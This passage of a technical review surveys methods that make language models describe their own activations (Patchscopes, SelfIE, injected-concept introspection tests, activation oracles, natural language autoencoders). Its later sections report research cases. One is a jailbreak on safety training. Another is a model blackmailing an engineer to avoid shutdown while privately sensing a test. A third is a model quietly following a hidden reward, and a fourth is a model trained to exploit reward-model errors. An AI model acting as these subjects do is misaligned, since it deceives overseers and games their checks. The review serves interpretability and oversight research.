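| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The activation seems to represent more of the name at each step, much as Kaplan and colleagues saw words form from their pieces. The last step is less certain, because Diana is the best-known Princess of Wales and the model could have named her from an activation that held only the title. However, it did not name her at layer 5, which suggests that layer 6 added something.

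They also compared the method with trained probes on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J. To find a country's largest city, for example, they inserted the activation for "States" in "United States" at the end of the prompt "The largest city in x". Patchscopes did significantly better on six kinds of fact, and the probes did significantly better on one. Patchscopes scored 51 percent on a country's currency, compared with 18 percent for the probe. On an object's general category, Patchscopes scored 55 percent and the probe scored 66 percent.

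The comparison favoured Patchscopes. Its answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced the right word within 20 tokens, whereas the probe made only one prediction. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe. In addition, the two methods measure different things. If an activation only identifies the United States, the model can still recall "New York City" during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer shows the model can work out the fact from the activation, even if the activation doesn't contain it explicitly.

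### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, SelfIE, at about the same time and tested it on Llama-2-70B-Chat. The user's message consists of five placeholder tokens, and the model's reply begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace the activation at each placeholder with the one under study, usually at layer 3, and the model completes the reply.

Once the model has written "Mount Everest", it may add "is a popular tourist attraction" from general knowledge. To separate the two parts, Chen and colleagues give each token $t_i$ of the description a relevance score,

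$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}) ,$$

where $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ the text written so far and $h$ the inserted activation. With invented numbers, "attraction" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.88 without it, for a score of 0.02. "Mount" might have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.001, for a score of about 0.60.

The score is harder to interpret in the middle of a name. If "Everest" already has a probability of 0.40 after "Mount", its score cannot exceed 0.60, even if the activation fully determines the word. As with Concept Lens, a high score may also come from related content, such as snow and great height, rather than from the name.

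Chen and colleagues tested this method on short accounts of events in a text-based game, where the correct answers were known. They took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the object's condition. The model chose correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the readout is informative but unreliable.

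Open-ended descriptions are harder to check. In one attack on the model's safety training, SelfIE associated a row of exclamation marks with urgency, and Chen and colleagues concluded that this urgency made the model comply. The description alone cannot establish that. They have better evidence from training the model against activations with harmful descriptions, which reduced the success of such attacks by 84.66 percent, though the training may also have changed things the descriptions don't cover. Gong and colleagues point out that a researcher would need a direction for a concept to swap it and observe the effect, and neither SelfIE nor Patchscopes provides one for the phrase it returns.

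### The unstated step in two-hop questions

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to look for intermediate answers in prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from him to Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model still answered correctly after they removed "Imagine" or "the performer of", because the model could have used a shortcut. They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately.

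They took the activation at "Imagine" from each layer and inserted it at every layer of the target run on the prompt about Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung. A readout succeeded if any of three sampled continuations named Lennon. The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of questions with a successful readout.

| Model | Intermediate found, right answers | Intermediate found, wrong answers | Errors fixed at "Imagine" | Errors fixed at "is" |
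|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56 | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49 | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 | 46 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63 | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75 | 78 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 73 | 61 | 63 | 62 |

In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, Lennon first became readable at layer 8 on average, and Yoko Ono at layer 17, at the final "is". This order is consistent with the model solving the first step before the second. But the target run could have produced Lennon on its own, because a description of the song "Imagine" would naturally mention him. Inserting the activation for "Imagine" from a sentence that doesn't ask about the song's performer would show how often this happens.

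Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they find the intermediate too late, in layers that no longer have the knowledge needed for the second step. To test this, they ran the same prompt again and copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position. This back-patching gives the model a second pass through some of its layers. It corrected 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, as the last two columns of the table show.

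These figures are upper limits, because an error counted as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. In practice, nobody would know in advance which pair to use. Some successes may also be due to chance, and testing an equal number of random disturbances would show how many. The evidence that the intermediate comes too late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate appeared three layers later on wrong answers than on right ones, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. Still, the corrections show that the model often had what it needed to answer, and that the order of processing was part of the problem.

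Ghandeharioun and colleagues had tried a related repair on 46 two-step questions, inserting the result of the first step where the second step needed it. Accuracy rose from 20 to 50 percent, though a question again counted as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer. They also had to know which part of the question expressed which step.

### Prompt, layer and strength

The result depends on choices unrelated to the activation's content, and different studies use different prompts under the name "SelfIE". For the SelfIE baseline in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the researchers replace a word's activation and ask the model to define the word. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a direct question for both SelfIE and Patchscopes, and selects the best layer on validation data. SelfIE scores from different papers may therefore not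 be comparable.

Inserting the activation at a late layer leaves traces of the placeholder. If the researcher replaces the activation of "x" at layer 20, the activations at that position in layers 1 to 19 still represent "x", and later tokens can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that this is why their descriptions of entities matched Wikipedia less well after about layer 5. Facts about a subject were also harder to extract when the source layer was late, probably because activations there increasingly represent the next token.

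An inserted activation can also be too weak to influence the text. *Superscopes* (2025) describes amplifying it first, which makes it possible to read MLP outputs, where Patchscopes rarely succeeds. Trained verbalizers also require choosing how strongly to insert the activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) adds a vector scaled to match the activation already at the placeholder, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports slightly better results with a stronger insertion.

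### Familiar associations override the activation

A model's learned associations can override the information in even a well-placed activation. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models source prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli", then inserted the activation for "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The models often answered "green".

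The readout named the colour in the source prompt 18.84 percent less often for objects for which a model strongly preferred one colour than for objects for which it did not. This figure is an average over four models, with a range from 11.84 to 28.47 percent. How often an object and a colour occur together in text partly predicted this bias.

Their remedy, BALOR, runs a second prompt that contains the ordinary word instead of the inserted activation: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" The scores from this prompt reflect only the model's expectations. BALOR subtracts them at each step:

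$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\big] .$$

Here $l$ is a token's score before the softmax, $T$ the prompt with the activation, $T^*$ the ordinary prompt and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. In an invented example, "green" scores 3 with the activation and 4 without it, while "purple" scores 2 with it and 0 without it. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected scores are $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$ for "green" and $2 \times 2 - 0 = 4$ for "purple", so the answer changes from "green" to "purple". SelfIE's relevance score makes a similar comparison, but only after the model has written the description.

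The next table shows the percentage of readouts that gave the colour from the source prompt, for objects with a strongly expected colour. The first prompt offers two colours. The second gives examples of other objects and their colours, then leaves a sentence for the model to complete.

| Model | Two options | Two options, BALOR | Examples | Examples, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 | 49.4 | 5.4 | 52.1 |
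| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1 | 71.7 | 14.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4 | 56.4 | 11.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2 | 73.5 | 18.4 | 68.9 |

The uncorrected results again show how much the prompt matters. BALOR also improved most results on gender, culture and age, though other methods sometimes improved them more. With example prompts about gender, BALOR raised Llama 2 7B from 34.9 to 37.7 percent, while the model reached 82.1 percent when simply instructed to use the evidence it had.

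The gains may overstate how much better BALOR reads the activation, because the correct colour in every source prompt was the less familiar one. A rule that always rejected the expected colour would score 100 percent on the two-option questions without using the activation. The example prompts are a harder test because the model could name any colour, but the correct one was still the object's second most common colour in text. Source prompts with the expected colour, such as green broccoli, would show whether BALOR follows the activation or just avoids the obvious answer.

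### Asking a model about its own state

In Patchscopes and SelfIE, the model receives the activation as if it were part of a text. A researcher can also ask a model directly what is happening inside it, but can't check the answer through conversation alone. Models have learned from many human descriptions of introspection and can produce similar ones whatever their activations contain.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by adding a known concept to the activations. The researcher then knows whether there is anything to report and what it is. Runs without an added concept show how often the model reports something that isn't there.

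Lindsey obtained a vector for a word by recording the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that word, then subtracting the average activation for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. Starting just before the question, Lindsey added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that has already started writing about the concept can infer the injection from its own text.

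Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the two best of the nine Claude models tested, all since superseded. It succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3 percent. Some variants trained to refuse less gave many false alarms, and no model without post-training detected injections more often than it gave false alarms.

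The model usually did not report weak injections, while strong ones dominated its output. At intermediate strengths, it sometimes denied an injection but mentioned the injected concept anyway. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". To test whether the model said "yes" only to have a reason to talk about the concept, Lindsey used a prompt that invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still reported an injection in 18 percent of 50 trials.

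In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that, without mentioning injections. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model more often said the word was intentional. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect, so the answer depended partly on the earlier activations. The model also invented reasons for having chosen the word, so an answer can depend on an internal state and still contain confabulation.

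### Detecting an injection and naming it

Later studies found that models detect injections more often than they identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 percent. Llama's ranges were 4 to 32 percent and 1 to 13 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but with only 30 and 50 of these runs, the true false-alarm rates could be several percent.

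Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 percent were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this account, when a model names the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to write the injected word.

Other results suggest that the content matters to some extent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the concept vectors alone predicted 44.4 percent of the variation in detection rates between concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6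 percentage points. The readout's information about which concept they had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take 3.17 bits, so the readout was still far from accurate.

A model's activations can also contain a signal that its answer doesn't show. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection. The last layers suppressed this difference. A general bias towards "yes" does not explain the increase, because injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions with the answer "no".

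Such a bias does explain the results on some smaller models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections raised the score of "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on questions about injected thoughts and on factual questions whose correct answer was "no". Qwen3-235B also showed some of this bias. At one combination of layer and strength, its responses in 29 percent of trials included a claim to feel as though it had hands, although reports of injected thoughts were more frequent.

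Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the text that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections above chance, but they also frequently reported an injection in the text-only trials. When the models could choose "manipulated text" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models may therefore answer "yes" because something in the context is unusual, without detecting a change to their activations.

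## Training a model to describe activations

Patchscopes and SelfIE give a model a kind of input that was absent from its training, so a poor description may result from the unfamiliar input rather than from information missing in the activation. Barez and colleagues present fine-tuning as the remedy, but fine-tuning requires correct text about each activation, and nobody knows everything an activation contains. Researchers have supervised this training with answers that follow from the source text, the source text itself, and a second model used to reconstruct the activation from its description.

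### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, much as others train language models to answer questions about images. Each training example begins with a control prompt, an instruction that gives the target model a known property. A proprietary language model writes the control prompt, a question about its effect, and the answer.

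In one example, the user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response, and later asks whether there is a thought-provoking idea it would like to discuss. The decoder receives activations $h_1,\dots,h_T$ from the exchange and the question $q$ of how the assistant engages the user. Training maximises the probability of the answer $a$, which mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics:

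$$\sum_{j} \log P(a_j \mid h_1,\dots,h_T,\ q,\ a_1,\dots,a_{j-1}) .$$

What the decoder learns depends on which positions supply the activations. Some training examples use only the instruction, so the decoder can succeed by recovering its words, which is text inversion. Others use only the user's message after the instruction. Those positions don't contain the instruction's words, so the decoder has to use the information that attention carried forward from them. A third kind adds the assistant's reply, which may reveal the answer openly.

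### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to a wider range of training tasks. Their prompt to the oracle states the layer the activations came from, followed by one placeholder token per activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ already at its placeholder:

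$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ has length 200, the oracle receives $v_i$ shrunk to length 10. This preserves the direction of $v_i$ but discards its original length, so the oracle cannot report anything encoded only in that length. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

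They trained on about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, on questions about sentiment, tense, truth and similar properties |
| Effects of instructions | 64,000 | Answers to the questions from *LatentQA* |

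Predicting the surrounding text needs no labels, so any corpus can supply examples. Even with the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture with 60 percent text prediction beat one with only the other two tasks on most measures. Two thirds of the classification examples contain a single activation, because the oracle could recover the words from a whole text's activations and classify those instead. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

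### Secrets that the prompt does not contain

The main tests used fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the oracle's training data. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from a prompt asking for the word, which the model avoided answering, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B secretly followed an encoded instruction in its prompt. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. Prompting the model in the right way worked better than either.

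Text inversion cannot explain the Taboo result, because neither the prompt nor the reply contains the word. But the oracle could have inferred it. A model ready to give hints about gold might represent metal, jewellery and the colour yellow, and an oracle could infer "gold" from these. Anthropic's summary of the work describes the same risk. A model may represent several details about a user without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict such traits might infer it from those details.

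The oracle has less room to infer answers when the biographies are invented. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. It answered correctly about 14 percent of the time on the open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy, and 35 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The scores may be low because the activations at the name don't reliably encode the facts. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance when the same facts appeared in yes-or-no questions.

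An oracle usually answers even when it has little evidence, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* treats its results as a reason to have less confidence in the released oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to reduce vague and invented answers with better training data.

### Natural language autoencoders

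Supervised training requires examples whose answers someone already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the known answers with a reconstruction test. A verbalizer, $AV$, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor, $AR$, sees only the text and predicts the activation. Training the two together minimises

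$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)} \big[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\big] .$$

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model that receives the activation in place of one token's input vector. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer under study, with a trained linear map and constant at the end. All activations are first scaled to length one.

The fraction of variance explained here compares $\mathcal{L}$ with the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that distance were 0.5, a score of 0.7 would mean an average squared error of 0.15. These scores can't be compared with the oracle lens's 31 percent, because the oracle lens whitens activations first.

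The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from texts to activations. The verbalizer cannot learn that way, because its output consists of sampled words, so it learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 .$$

For the open models, the training algorithm samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards. If three descriptions led to errors of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35, the algorithm would make the first two more likely because their errors are below the average of 0.20, and the third less likely because its error is above it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

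Training from plain copies of the target model was unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

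Opus wrote the summaries from the text alone, without access to the activation, so it had to imagine what a model would be "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions also keep the style of the summaries throughout training.

Descriptions became more informative on all five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports, in a more cautious early assessment, that the descriptions were often plausible but lost a lot of information and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

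### Editing an explanation to change the output

The reconstructor makes it possible to turn a change in wording into a change in the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally completes the couplet with "rabbit". The verbalizer already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in this explanation. They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two reconstructions:

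$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} .$$

At steering strengths of $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor found a direction that influences a rhyme several words later, but it is weaker evidence that the original explanation was accurate, because a strong push towards "mouse" might override whatever rhyme the model had planned. Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

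A second experiment used an edit that did not name the desired output. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token of the system prompt and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common than after steering with a random vector. Promoting a particular word cannot explain this effect, so it is better evidence that the explanation captured how the model represented the situation. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

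Explanations have also led to findings that researchers could check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model began writing in it, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

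### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently, and its output may not mention the test. In a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether the model actually believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the explanations changed as expected.

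For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and had a grader look for signs of evaluation awareness in the explanations. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the grader flagged at least one explanation. The grader agreed with human labels on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare test transcripts with ordinary use | Awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, 7 of which had no spoken awareness; 4% on ordinary coding transcripts |
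| Steer the model towards or away from "this is a test" | Awareness moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Awareness equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

The first and third manipulations also change the text. A verbalizer that recognised the style of a benchmark question from the activation could produce the same results, even if the model had drawn no conclusion about being tested. Steering avoids this problem when the prompt stays the same, but the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have detected the vector itself. Together, the three results show that the explanations respond to information about testing, but they do not establish how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

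The measure also misses some awareness, and on the blackmail evaluation it found less than the model expressed openly. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model expressed its suspicion, but even the explanations at neighbouring tokens did not mention that suspicion. A score of 20 percent does not mean the model thinks there is a 20 percent chance it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions.

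Another experiment tested whether explanations can help uncover a hidden goal, using a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Agents with a verbalizer could identify this goal without access to the training data. The result depended on the layer. Explanations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model errors, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

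### Reliable themes and unreliable details

Claims about the text a model has read are easier to check than claims about its beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim and compare it with the document. Claims about themes were true most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about specific details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the document's subject. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records that the text did not mention.

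Claims that appeared in explanations at several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. But activations at neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their explanations are not independent, and the verbalizer can make the same wrong guess at several tokens.

An explanation written without a question has an advantage over an oracle's answer because a question's wording can't influence it. Asking whether a model represents the user as Russian suggests an answer, whereas the verbalizer mentioned Russian without such a hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalizers into oracles using the questions from *LatentQA*, rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about making brand names memorable. Starting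 from a trained verbalizer improved the oracles, but pretraining on the simpler task of reproducing the preceding text often worked about as well and took less compute.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee true sentences

Suppose a verbalizer writes "King Jungjong" whenever a text concerns the Joseon dynasty, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of Korean history in general and still approximate the activation well. The false detail then doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and may even improve it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

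The loss itself shows why. Let $\pi$ be any reversible change to the text, such as swapping "Russian" and "Korean" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses it before reading, then

$$\lVert h - AR(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) \rVert^2 = \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2 .$$

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, although true statements about Russian have become false statements about Korean. The loss depends on how well the texts distinguish activations, not on what the words mean to a human reader. Only the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it favour the usual meanings.

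Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so a code based on exact wording or order is unlikely. But a false name usually remains false after a paraphrase, and a consistent swap of "Russian" and "Korean" would survive translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a stricter test, which compares the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to an independent one that could not have learned a private code with it. According to *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruction may depend on the general gist or on such codes without confirming individual claims.

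Truth helps reconstruction to some extent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim increased the error more, on average, than removing a false one, although the pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims. Even so, the confabulation rate in their models stayed roughly flat with further training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. A modified version of the method, Flow-NLA, limited the increase while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

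### Recovering the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* responds to these problems by splitting the task in two. An inverter first tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation at its last token, without seeing any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. If the final answer names the wrong host of an awards ceremony, a researcher can check whether the error was already in the reconstruction or came from the second model.

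The inverter first learns to reproduce the source text word for word. It then generates eight reconstructions for each activation and learns to prefer the better ones according to the reward

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A .$$

$G$ measures whether the reconstruction conveys the main idea, $D$ measures whether it answers a question about a detail, and $A$ measures how well its names and numbers match those in the source. This reward compares text with text, so an invented name lowers the score. In a natural language autoencoder, the same name can be harmless if the reconstructor has learned to use it.

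The next table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama also as the decoder. It includes *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), whose adapter design the inverter borrows. The first column of figures gives the average of the scores for main ideas and details on ordinary texts, and the second shows how well each method recovered the intent of harmful requests. The last two columns give the share of clinical summaries for which each method reported the patient's name correctly and the share for which it made one up.

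| Method | Ordinary texts | Intent | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| *LatentQA* | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Inverter, before preference training | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Inverter, after four rounds | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The inverter mostly leaves the name out, so it invents far fewer names than the other methods but almost never gives the right one. The preference training does not explain this, because the inverter invented few names before it and slightly more afterwards. A likelier reason is that the other methods have to answer a direct question about the name, while a reconstruction can omit it.

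The gain on ordinary texts is harder to judge because Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards for main ideas and details during training and then scored the final test. Qwen3-32B also used the inverter's text to answer the questions, while the 8-billion-parameter models compared with it answered the questions themselves. The gain on harmful requests is better evidence that the method generalises, because a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored that test.

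Preference training also made some results worse. After four rounds, 28 percent of the reconstructions were mostly repeated phrases, up from less than 1 percent. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 percent, no better than answering without the activation.

The approach makes text inversion visible but does not go beyond it. On the black-hole prompt, a perfect inverter would return the riddle, and the second model would have to solve it.

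### One decoder for several models

All the verbalizers described before *Faithful Activation Verbalization* are copies of the model whose activations they describe. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses one decoder for several different models. A separate adapter for each model and layer converts an activation into vectors that the decoder can process like the input vectors of ordinary tokens. The adapter first learns to make the frozen decoder reproduce the source text, and then the adapter and decoder train together on questions about the text.

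The smaller Qwen3-4B decoder described activations from Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama itself did, averaging 0.369 to Llama's 0.379 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers. A decoder trained on Qwen's own activations scored 0.346 when only a new adapter was trained for Llama. The same 4-billion-parameter decoder could also read activations from the much larger Yi-1.5-34B. A decoder therefore does not need to share the target model's weights to recover information about the input text. These tests do not show whether the same is true of a model's conclusions or intentions.

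An ablation separated what the decoder learned about the questions from what it extracted from the activation. With the adapter's output removed, fine-tuning still improved the decoder considerably on classification questions, evidently because it had learned which kinds of answer were likely, but the decoder remained weak on facts and summaries. A correct fact about a particular text is therefore stronger evidence that a verbalizer has extracted information from an activation than a good score on a yes-or-no question.

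### Describing differences between activations

An auditor often wants to know what fine-tuning changed in a model, and the difference between activations before and after fine-tuning may isolate this better than either activation alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach on models they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports. They gave the oracle the difference on an unrelated prompt, and an agent used the oracle's descriptions to guess what had changed. The agent's guesses received an average grade of 2 out of 5, meaning they typically identified the subject of the training but not the problem with the advice. An earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, did equally well. It combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, and needs tuning for each task.

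A verbalizer trained on single activations need not make sense of a difference. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested this with word analogies, such as

$$h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman}) .$$

If descriptions follow the arithmetic, this vector should produce "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations in four models, the descriptions named the target word 80 to 87 percent of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They almost never named the subtracted word. Even when the last word's activation alone never led to the target, the combined vector did so in 77 to 82 percent of descriptions, so association with the last word does not account for the result.

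They then reused the verbalizers on fine-tuned versions of the original models, without retraining them. On lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, the reconstructions were about as good as before, and sometimes better. On Llama-3.3-70B, the variance explained fell by 0.31 on average for prompts related to the fine-tuning. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with extensive further training on code had changed so much that the verbalizer no longer worked.

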